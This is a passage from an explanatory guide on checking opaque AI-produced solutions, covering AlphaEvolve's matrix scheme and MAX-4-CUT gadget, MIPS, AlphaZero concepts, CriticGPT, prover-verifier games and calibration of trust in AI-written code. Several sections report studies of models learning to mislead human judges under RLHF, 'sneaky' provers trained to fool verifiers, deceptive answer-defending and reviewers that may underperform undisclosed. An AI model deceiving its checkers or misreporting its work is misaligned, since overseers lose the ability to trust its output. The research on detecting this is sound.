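Changes of this kind turn any multiplication scheme into another with the same number of multiplications. A few of them only reorder the 48 products in AlphaEvolve's scheme. Dumas and colleagues worked with a set of 32 such changes and found that the products fall into a family of 32 and a family of 16, each generated by applying the changes to one "seed" product. Two seeds and four basic changes therefore produce all 48 products, so a person no longer has to deal with 48 unrelated formulas.

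This made it possible to fix a practical defect. AlphaEvolve's scheme uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Davis objected in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (June 2025) that one complex multiplication takes three ordinary ones, so multiplying two matrices of ordinary numbers could take from 50 to 144 multiplications. To get a version without complex numbers, Dumas and colleagues only had to find a change that removed them from the two seeds and the four basic changes, because everything else follows from those. They found one, and the new scheme works in any number system that allows division by 2.

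That answers Davis's objection about complex numbers, but he also doubted that the result mattered much in theory. Applied recursively to large n×n matrices, the scheme takes time proportional to about n^2.79, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's method and n^2.37 for the best known methods, which are completely impractical.

People have continued to work on the scheme. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) improved the scheme's accuracy. Dumas and colleagues revised their own paper in July 2026 and still describe the origins of such symmetries as unclear. The symmetries also do not show whether 47 multiplications would be enough.

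### The MAX-4-CUT gadget

People have learned much less about how another AlphaEvolve result works. It concerns MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Researchers believe that finding the best division of a large network is infeasible, so they study how close to the best an efficient program can be guaranteed to get.

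To prove a limit, researchers translate a problem already known to be hard into MAX-4-CUT by replacing each condition in the original problem with a small network called a gadget. The gadget has a fixed size, but the theorem built on it covers networks of every size. A better gadget strengthens the theorem without changing the rest of the proof.

Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to find a gadget with 19 variables, in which some links have 1,429 times the weight of others. With it, they proved that no efficient program can guarantee a division more than 98.7% as good as the best one, unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. The previous proven limit was 98.83%.

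The evidence that the gadget works is very strong, because the researchers checked the final version by brute force, covering all 4^19 (about 275 billion) ways to divide 19 variables into four groups. This was too slow to repeat for every candidate during the search, so they also had AlphaEvolve speed up the checking program, by a factor of 10,000. The main difficulty was that AlphaEvolve could produce checkers that were faster but wrong. Neither a set of test cases nor an AI judge was strict enough alone to catch them all, but people who inspected the results found that the two together were. The theorem does not depend on the fast checker.

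Nobody has given a comparable explanation of the gadget's form. The gadgets that AlphaEvolve found for dividing networks into three groups are much easier to study. Their weights never exceed 3, and a colleague of the researchers reproduced one by hand. The researchers also showed that this nine-variable gadget is the best possible of its kind.

Some of the strangeness of the larger gadget may come from the search rather than the problem. AlphaEvolve's search used weights with decimal places, and scaling and rounding turned them into whole numbers between 1 and 1,429. One could test this by simplifying the weights a few at a time and recalculating the limit. If the limit stayed at 98.7% with small weights, people would have a better chance of understanding the gadget.

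Looking for symmetry does not always help. Nagda and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to find a gadget for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places. People designing gadgets by hand often use symmetry to narrow the search, but here the improvement seemed to depend on the gadget being asymmetric.

### Turning a neural network into a program

A neural network has no lines of code to inspect, but an engineer can record its internal values, and sometimes these reveal a simple procedure. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small networks that read a list one item at a time and update an internal state as they go. Their method, MIPS, has five steps:

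1. Train the smallest network that does the task perfectly on test inputs.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs.
3. Record the internal state on many inputs. If the states form tight clusters or a regular grid, replace them with bits or whole numbers.
4. Make a table of how each input changes the state, and find the simplest formula that fits.
5. Put the formulas into a Python program.

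One network had learned to add binary numbers digit by digit. Its internal states formed four clusters, enough to represent two bits, and MIPS extracted these rules, shown here with clearer names:

```
digit = 1 if carry + s + t is odd, otherwise 0
carry = 1 if carry + s + t > 1, otherwise 0
```

Here s and t are the next digits of the two numbers, and both rules use the old carry. This is the method children learn at school. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly. A team could use that program instead of the network, so it would not need to trust the network.

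The second step can make a large difference. For a network that added up the last five numbers it had read, MIPS without that step produced a correct program full of constants such as 198 and 483. With the step, MIPS produced a program that stored the last five numbers and added them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not solve. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples, solved 30. A network had learned every task perfectly, so in its 30 failures MIPS was unable to extract a program from what the network had learned. In some cases, noise blurred the clusters. In others, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network stored information in continuously varying quantities that did not form clusters. The networks were also tiny, with at most 81 numbers in their internal state, so these results from early 2024 are weak evidence of whether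 the method would work on a large language model.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can sometimes learn from a network that nobody has turned into a program. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and it learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in the network, although the network had never seen a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

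They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with sequences that it had considered and rejected. For each sequence, they recorded the network's internal values, z, and searched for a list of weights, v, such that

```
v · z(preferred) >= v · z(rejected)     at every step
```

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives a score for each position. The researchers kept as few non-zero weights as possible, so that v would pick out one feature of the preferred play. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

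The researchers then kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system learn more quickly to play similar positions, and only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.

In one chess position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue attacking the black king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to c1 and began regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. This plan was slow and relieved the pressure on the king, but it was the only one that kept White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that such labels oversimplify.

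*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint, describes using examples to teach AlphaZero's chess concepts to four leading grandmasters. The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. The preprint reports that all four improved and that their comments showed they understood AlphaZero's plans. Improvement meant choosing AlphaZero's moves more often, so some of it may have come from getting used to its style. Because the study had only four players, it shows that this kind of teaching is possible but not how well it works in general.

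*AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that human Go players have improved by learning from superhuman systems, and that models can now explain their moves in English. These explanations may still be shallow, however. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tested whether the ideas in language models' explanations of chess moves also applied to new positions. The models did surprisingly poorly, often relying on superficial features of the board.

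Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, looks for properties that appear after one move but not after the alternative, much as Schut and colleagues compared preferred and rejected play. It improved every tested model's results and nearly tripled the average score. It also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi without further adjustment.

### Solutions with no short explanation

Sometimes the experiments fail because there is no short explanation to find. Most possible objects have no short description, which can be shown by counting. There are 2^1000 different files of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2^980 descriptions shorter than 980 bits. Each description specifies only one file, so fewer than one file in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than itself.

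Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that most problems people care about have a structure that short programs can capture. But a solution can combine a simple part with an irregular one. In a neural network or a gadget with hundreds of unrelated weights, the irregular part may be necessary, and an engineer can then describe it only by listing all of it. A short description can also be hard to understand, and Fung's three lines are an example.

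No general method can find the shortest description of every object, so a team that has failed to find an explanation usually cannot tell whether one exists. Setting a time limit before starting is therefore sensible. If the time runs out, the team should still record what the experiments established, such as which parts matter and which conditions make the solution fail, because these facts are useful even without an explanation.

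## Using a second AI system to check or rewrite the solution

Engineers who cannot understand a solution can ask a second AI system to review it and report faults, or to translate it into a form that people can check. Either way, the engineers need some reason to trust the second system, which may be as opaque to them as the first.

### CriticGPT

In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find faults in code that ChatGPT had written. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the training:

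1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing AI critic missed at least once in three attempts.
2. The contractors compared several critiques of the altered code. They knew where the bug was, so they could tell which critiques had found it.
3. A scoring model learned to predict the contractors' ratings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would score well.

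One program in the study was supposed to open only files in the folder /safedir, and it checked whether the file's path began with those letters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. For example, the program would open a file in /safedir_old.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT also reported many more trivial or imaginary problems. The two results are connected because a critic that makes more comments is more likely both to mention the real bug and to say something false. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the ones they disagreed with, their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer false claims.

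The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of such answers. CriticGPT was therefore useful, although people did not judge most of the problems it reported to be serious. The programs in the study were short, so the results don't show how well it would review a change spread over many files.

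### Detection and false alarms

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of faulty changes that it reports, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes that it reports as faulty. Suppose 5% of an agent's changes are faulty, and a reviewer has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 changes, it reports 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Fewer than a third of its reports are correct, and it misses ten faulty changes.

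*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives comparable figures for exam questions. One model answered a question and defended its answer, and a second model could accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest part of the argument. The questions were GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows how often the second model accepted the original answer unchanged.

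| Answering model | Checking model | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

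On the science questions, both checkers stopped most wrong answers but failed to accept at least a third of the right ones. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the important claims. A reviewer's accuracy on easy programs is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on hard ones.

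Newer models have replaced all of these. Checking code also differs from checking exam answers, partly because a reviewer can run code. But reviewers that only read the work have also done poorly on programming tasks. As described earlier, GPT-5.3-Codex approved about a quarter of its own specifications that had already failed a test.

Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet the right answers to the science questions and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6% of the wrong answers, and 9% when Sonnet also knew it was facing a smaller model, a difference that could be due to chance. These tests cover only two kinds of deception, and a model trained to deceive the checker might succeed much more often.

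### Prover-verifier games

A translator tries to make a solution more legible, meaning that a person or a weaker checker can more easily tell whether it is right. Training a model only to get right answers can make its solutions less legible. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model this way on school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem several times within one solution, and later its writing became largely unintelligible. As training went on, contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

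To prevent this, the researchers trained the model in a game between two players. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, a much smaller model, judges them. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones. The researchers know the answers to all the problems, so they can label the examples.
2. The prover receives other problems, each with a randomly chosen role. In the helpful role, it should write a right solution that the verifier will accept. In the sneaky role, it should write a wrong solution that the verifier will accept.
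3. The prover learns from rewards. In the version that worked best, a solution with an above-average score from the verifier earned points if it suited the role and lost points if it did not. A solution with a below-average score always lost points.

The researchers then added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's examples, reset both models to their original state, and started another round. The sneaky solutions train the verifier to detect subtler errors. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that the stricter verifier will accept, and the researchers hope people will also find these solutions easier to check.

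People did judge the helpful prover's solutions more quickly and accurately after more rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and many more of them were right. However, the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for right answers. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

The game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool in later rounds, and the prover's solutions were hard to read. The researchers suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it, though they could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause.

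The game also trains a model to deceive. In a pilot study, people got worse at spotting the errors in sneaky solutions as the rounds went on, although the researchers warn that the pilot had design flaws. The experiment used only one set of fairly easy problems with known answers, so it is weak evidence about programs.

### Separating solving from translating

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might shrink if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, February 2026) tested this idea. Kim and Lee first trained a solver only to get right answers, then left it unchanged. They trained a translator to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier would accept it, without changing the solver's final answer. They also trained a "sneaky" translator to argue for wrong answers,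 which gave the verifier practice at rejecting them.

The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions were right for 56.9%. A model trained in the ordinary game got only 22.3%, though part of that gap may be because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution. The models were small and old. Kim and Lee observed only that the translations became shorter and better organised, and nobody tested whether people found them easier to check.

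The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. A clear translation is therefore not evidence that the answer is right, and somebody still has to check the answer. Kim and Lee penalised convincing translations of wrong answers during training, but this requires problems with known answers.

For programs, keeping the answer means behaving the same way as the original on every permitted input. Suppose an AI system rewrites an opaque payroll program as a readable one and corrects a mistake in the overtime rules without flagging it. An engineer who reads the new version will find nothing wrong, but the company still runs the old version, which has the mistake. The team should either run the readable version or check that the two are equivalent.

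### Models that prove their answers

Kirchner's verifier was a trained model, so a capable enough prover might always be able to fool it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a fixed verifier that people write by hand and prove sound. The trained model, called a Self-Proving Model, produces an answer together with a proof for the verifier to check. This resembles the certifying algorithms described earlier, except that a trained model writes the certificate.

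Their example is finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair 3 and −2:

```
3 × 30 + (−2) × 42 = 6
```

The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is true. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides the left-hand side, which equals 6, so it cannot be larger than 6. If the model wrongly answered 3, no proof it gave would pass the check, because adding and subtracting multiples of 30 and 42 always gives a multiple of 6.

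The best model, whose training examples included intermediate steps of the calculation, gave the right answer for 98.6% of pairs and a valid proof for 96.0%. A similar model trained without those steps got 98.8% of its answers right but proved only 60.3% of them. So a model can learn to give right answers long before it learns to prove them.

The method's main limitation is that each task needs its own verifier and its own trained model. Many tasks also have no known check that is easier than redoing the work.

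### Checking a claim by asking questions

When no program can check a claim, a person may still be able to check it one detail at a time. Zhang and colleagues call this verifiability without transparency, because the person doesn't need to see how the model reached its answer.

Suppose a model outputs a conference timetable and a statement that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as "Lee's two sessions do not overlap", and picks one at random. The model identifies the relevant entries, and the organiser compares them with the original records. If at least one of 100 requirements fails, this check has at least a 1 in 100 chance of finding a failure, whatever the model outputs.

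The method limits the risk of accepting a false claim only under certain conditions:

- The claim and the records must stay fixed. If the model revises the timetable, the review starts again.
- Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, even if the model tries to hide the problem.
- The person must have a known minimum chance of carrying out each check correctly.

Accepting true claims also requires a model that reliably supplies the details and a person with time for enough checks. If d is the chance that a correct check exposes a false claim, and c is the chance that the person carries it out correctly, then

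```
chance that a false claim passes one check   <= 1 − c × d
chance that a false claim passes n checks    <= (1 − c × d)^n
```

For the timetable, d is 0.01. If c is 0.9, the organiser needs 332 successful checks to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%. Checking every entry in the list twice would take only 200 checks and, under the same assumption about human error, would leave at most a 1% chance of missing a conflict. Random questions work poorly here because there may be only one conflict among many sound entries.

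Random checks work far better when each one tests the whole answer. To test whether C is the product of the matrices A and B, a person can choose a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes much less arithmetic than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C fails at least half the time. If the person picks a new random column for each check, a wrong C has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five checks.

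Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on people and assumed their figures for human error. They also excluded claims about how a program behaves on every input, so the method can help someone check a timetable that a program produced, but it cannot establish that the program always produces good ones.

### Faults that both systems miss

If the writing model misunderstands a request, a reviewer with similar training may misunderstand it in the same way. Some of the paired specifications in *AUXSPEC* contained the same misunderstanding. A reviewer that tends to miss the same faults as the writer helps less than its detection rate suggests. This overlap is particularly likely when the writer has already checked its own work and removed the faults it could recognise.

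Models may also favour their own work. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which AI judges preferred their own answers. Using a different model to review the solution, and hiding which model wrote it, should reduce this bias, though different models can still make the same mistakes.

A reviewer may also perform below its ability without disclosing this, so an empty list of faults does not prove that the reviewer checked the solution thoroughly.

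### Training a model to win approval

Training a model on people's approval can make its wrong programs more convincing. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited ten students with Python experience and gave them ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the program and write their own tests, but they wrote an average of only two or three simple ones. The researchers therefore used the two simplest tests for each problem as a stand-in for human approval, and rewarded a model when its programs passed them.

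After this training, the students approved the model's programs more often, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests.

The model's wrong programs had become harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated branches, so the students had to rely more on their tests. In one case, a program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of that set but usually failed the student's first test.

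When the researchers rewarded the model for passing all the tests instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less. The damage therefore came from the choice of reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The model was small, and a reward based on two tests only approximates real human approval, so current models may behave differently.

The same problem can arise with an AI reviewer. Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers that were rewarded only for convincing the verifier, not for being right. Against the weaker verifiers, the provers' accuracy eventually fell below 20%. An agent that keeps revising a program until an AI reviewer approves it is under similar pressure, though it usually has far fewer attempts. The team should give the final review to a reviewer whose comments the agent has never seen.

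### Findings that engineers can confirm

An AI reviewer can reach the right verdict but give useless reasons for it. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives examples from mathematics problems. In one, about a watch that loses two and a half minutes a day, an AI verifier correctly marked a solution as wrong but wrote in its feedback that the calculation and the answer were correct. That feedback would not have helped anyone correct the solution.

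Reviewers are most useful when they report faults that engineers can confirm without trusting them. For the program that should open only files in /safedir, the comment "path handling may be insecure" leaves the engineer with an investigation. A failing test is much better:

```
open_file("/safedir_old/pay.txt")
expected: refused
actual:   file opened
```

The engineer can run this in seconds, and it stays useful as a test after someone has fixed the program. A reviewer that produces such tests can have a high false-alarm rate without wasting much time, because a computer can discard every report that does not reproduce.

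An engineer still has to check the expected result against the specification. If a reviewer's test expects 1, 3, 4 after duplicates are removed from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program that correctly keeps one copy of each number will fail it. The reviewer should therefore quote the requirement that the program supposedly breaks. For a fault that no ordinary test can show, such as a secret leaking through timing, it can supply a measurement or the exact steps an attacker would take.

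Confirmed findings show that a program has faults, but not how many the reviewer missed. To estimate how many it misses, a team can plant faults in its own code, as OpenAI's contractors did, and count how many the reviewer reports. The planted faults should resemble mistakes that agents have made in the team's own projects, since a reviewer that catches every swapped plus sign may still miss a misread requirement. The team can also estimate the false-alarm rate by running the reviewer on code with a long, clean record.

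## Matching confidence to the evidence

A team may have passing tests, a clean review and a convincing explanation for a program and still not know how confident to be in it. The team can check whether its trust is calibrated, meaning that it trusts more reliable solutions more and less reliable ones less, by comparing its decisions with what later turns out to be true.

### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

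Suppose an AI agent writes 1,000 changes to a payroll system, and 900 of them are right. The team accepts every change that its reviewer passes:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |

```
over-reliance  = wrong changes accepted / all wrong changes = 30/100 = 30%
under-reliance = right changes rejected / all right changes = 45/900 = 5%
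```

A single accuracy figure would not show most of this. The team makes the right decision 92.5% of the time. A team that accepted every change would be right 90% of the time, but its over-reliance would be 100%. Matching the overall level of trust to the agent's success rate is not enough either, because a team that accepted nine changes in ten at random would still accept 90% of the wrong ones.

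In a real project, nobody knows the true totals, but the team can estimate them by examining a random sample of accepted and rejected changes far more thoroughly than usual. The sample has to include rejected changes because people seldom look at those again and so rarely discover that they turned down good work.

### Combining several checks

The same counts show how much a review should affect the team's confidence. Before the review, each change has a 90% chance of being right. The reviewer passes 95% of the right changes and 30% of the wrong ones, so 885 of the 1,000 changes pass. Of those, 855 are right, so a pass raises the chance that a change is right to 96.6%. A rejection lowers it to 39%, because 45 of the 115 rejected changes are right.

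Now suppose a second reviewer is equally accurate and makes mistakes unrelated to the first reviewer's. Of the changes that passed the first review, these pass the second:

```
right:  855 × 0.95 = 812.25
wrong:   30 × 0.30 =   9
share right = 812.25 / 821.25 = 98.9%
```

If the second reviewer instead always gives the same verdict as the first, it passes all 885 changes, and the figure stays at 96.6% despite the money spent on the second review.

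Real reviewers usually fall in between. Suppose 10 of the 100 wrong changes come from a misreading of the request that all of the team's AI reviewers share. Adding more of these reviewers will never catch those ten. Even if they caught the other 90 and never rejected a right change, 900 of the 910 accepted changes would be right, which is 98.9%, the same as with two independent reviewers. A person who reads the request afresh might catch the ten, and so might tests whose expected answers come from the old payroll program.

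Agreement between models can be misleading. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to predict, before any work began, whether an agent would complete each of 100 programming tasks. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Confidence in the code also depends on the starting estimate, which should come from the agent's record on similar work. If the agent gets only 35% of such tasks right, the first reviewer's approval raises the probability that the code is correct to 63%, and a second, independent approval raises it to 84%. A team that started at 90% would be far too confident after the same two reviews.

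### How reviewers decide

Few reviewers make such calculations. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. About 65% said they started with less trust in the AI-written changes, while 35% reported equal or greater trust.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
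|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block a change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Respondents were also more likely to run or inspect the tests on AI-written changes (65%, compared with 52%), even though fewer treated tests as sufficient grounds for approval. Not relying on tests alone is reasonable if the agent wrote them, because they may repeat its misreading of the request. But people cannot reason through all the critical cases of an opaque solution, so reviewers who require this will have to block the solution or lower their standard.

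The survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that respondents considered AI-written changes less acceptable than human ones, even when the AI-written changes passed the automated checks. The gap was largest for refactoring, where 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower and 21 rated it higher. This caution seems justified, because AI refactorings often alter a program's behaviour.

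Both surveys record what people say they do. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and others, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no clear effect on their decisions. They accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, which is when reviewers most need to be careful.

In another survey, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Nearly all had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported more such bugs, but the survey cannot show whether one caused the other.

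Engineers may also fail to adjust their trust to the stakes. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them program with an AI assistant. The engineers trusted routine code and security-critical code to a similar degree. None mentioned security in their first request to the assistant, even though some had just explained the relevant risks in the interview.

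People's feelings of trust are a poor substitute for counting their decisions. For *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, 34 people with programming experience each judged nine small Python changes. An AI system advised them to accept or reject each change, with one of three levels of explanation:

| What participants saw | Trust rating out of 5 | Followed the advice |
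|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Advice with reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Advice with reasons and explanations attached to the code | 3.99 | 77% |

The fullest explanations earned the highest trust, but people followed the advice most often when they saw only the reasons (89%, compared with 77% for the fullest explanations). That difference could be due to chance, and a programming error also paired some changes with some levels of explanation more often than it should have. The advice always matched the decision that the real project had made. If that decision was right, everyone who went against the advice was under-relying on it. The rates of under-reliance were then 11% with only the reasons, 23% with the fullest explanations and 33% in the remaining condition. The experiment included no wrong advice, so it did not measure over-reliance.

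Confidence was also a poor guide to what needed checking among the scientists O'Brien and colleagues studied. Those with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves, while those with more experience tended to trust themselves more. Respondents were especially confident about charts, although a chart can look right and still leave out half of the data. One said of generated plots, "I probably accept it immediately".

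### Models' confidence in their own code

A team could save a lot of reviewing if AI systems could reliably identify which of their programs were wrong. A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 80% of the programs it rates as 80% likely to be correct should be correct. To be useful, the ratings must also be higher for correct programs than for incorrect ones. A model that succeeds on 35% of tasks and reports 35% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which programs to accept.

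Kaddour and colleagues tested both properties on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files in a real project. After an agent finished a task, a second agent using the same model read the result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

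The estimates also did little to separate successes from failures. Given one success and one failure, the models would rate the success higher 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made before the work began were slightly better for all three models, perhaps because a plausible-looking solution raises later estimates even when it is wrong, but the differences could be due to chance.

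Asking the second agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the overconfidence. For one task where the solution had failed, an ordinary reviewer saw a sensible-looking one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave the new field out of its output, and gave it 25%. This review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for right and wrong solutions by about the same amount, so the model became less overconfident but no better at telling which solutions had failed. The other two models lowered their estimates more for wrong solutions, though the evidence for this is weak.

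*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) examined 36,000 programs from three models. It found widespread overconfidence about whether the code was secure, and even more about whether it worked. Newer models have replaced all three and may be less overconfident, but studies of smaller or older models found the same problem.

Confidence figures could also come from the probability that a model assigns to each piece of text as it writes. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested 17 measures, many based on these probabilities, on four small open models. None reliably separated correct programs from incorrect ones. In their example, a program that should compare every pair of items in a list compares only neighbours. Each line is ordinary code that the model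 rates as likely, so the wrong program gets about the same probability as the right one.

A team can correct a model's overconfident figures by recording them and checking how often the programs turn out to be right. If programs rated at 90% succeed half the time, the team should read 90% as 50%. This correction worked almost perfectly on average for GPT-5.2-Codex, but it did not show which programs would fail. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) adds that the usual correction is unreliable or untested for tasks such as program repair. A team should give a model's stated confidence almost no weight until its own records show that the model is less confident in the programs that fail.

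### Reducing over-reliance

Being stricter is the simplest way to accept fewer wrong solutions, but it usually means rejecting more right ones. Suppose the payroll reviewer becomes stricter and accepts 15% of wrong changes instead of 30%, but only 80% of right changes instead of 95%. With 100 wrong changes and 900 right ones, the team accepts 15 fewer wrong changes and rejects 135 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong change does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A wrong change would do that much harm in a radiotherapy machine, but not in a script that renames photographs.

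Other methods aim to help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to engage with a task before they saw the AI's answer. This reduced over-reliance but took more effort. A code reviewer could do something similar by writing down the expected output for two or three awkward inputs before opening the change. People also rely on AI more when its answers take more effort to check, so it helps to give them a test they can run in seconds. Somebody has to prepare that test, and it must check the behaviour that matters.

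Bappy and colleagues describe research in which seeing several answers that disagreed made people rely less on a language model. A team could compare the outputs of several versions of a program, as TiCoder does, but it would have to generate the extra versions. Bappy and colleagues also describe another experiment, in which security reminders led developers to use less insecure code.

Labeling AI-written code takes little effort, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In a laboratory study of 28 people, disclosing that code came from an AI system led to more checking of some kinds and better repairs, while the larger experiment by Singh and others found no clear effect on acceptance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that labeling code does not verify it, and that labels may lose their effect once nearly every change carries one. Where AI writes most of a company's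 code, labels would do little to help reviewers decide where to look.

Reviewers would probably benefit from knowing which parts of a change are risky. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) asked 17 practitioners about reviewing AI-written changes that spanned several files. Trust problems received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous". A central complaint was that agents present all their code with equal confidence, which can force reviewers to check every line with equal care.

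Seven of the practitioners then helped design a review tool with three levels. A reviewer starts with an overview of the whole change, then looks at the riskier files and lines, and finally examines small groups of edits that have to go together. The tool treats a line as riskier if people have rarely changed it before. In a follow-up survey of 43 practitioners, 52% expected the tool to reduce the effort of judging whether a change was trustworthy. They had seen only an animated demonstration, and about a third had taken part in the earlier workshops, so the survey measured the design's appeal rather than its effect on decisions. The researchers discarded another 54 responses that appeared to come from language models.

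With such a tool, reviewers may skip a faulty line because it carries no warning. The type of warning also matters. According to O'Brien and colleagues, marking likely errors can direct programmers' attention to them, but in one study, highlighting words to which a model had assigned low probability did not change what programmers did.

### Writing an assurance case

Once a team has decided to rely on a solution, it should record why. An assurance case is a written argument that a system is good enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. A short one for split_bonus, the function that divides a bonus among a team, might look like this:

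| Part | Entry |
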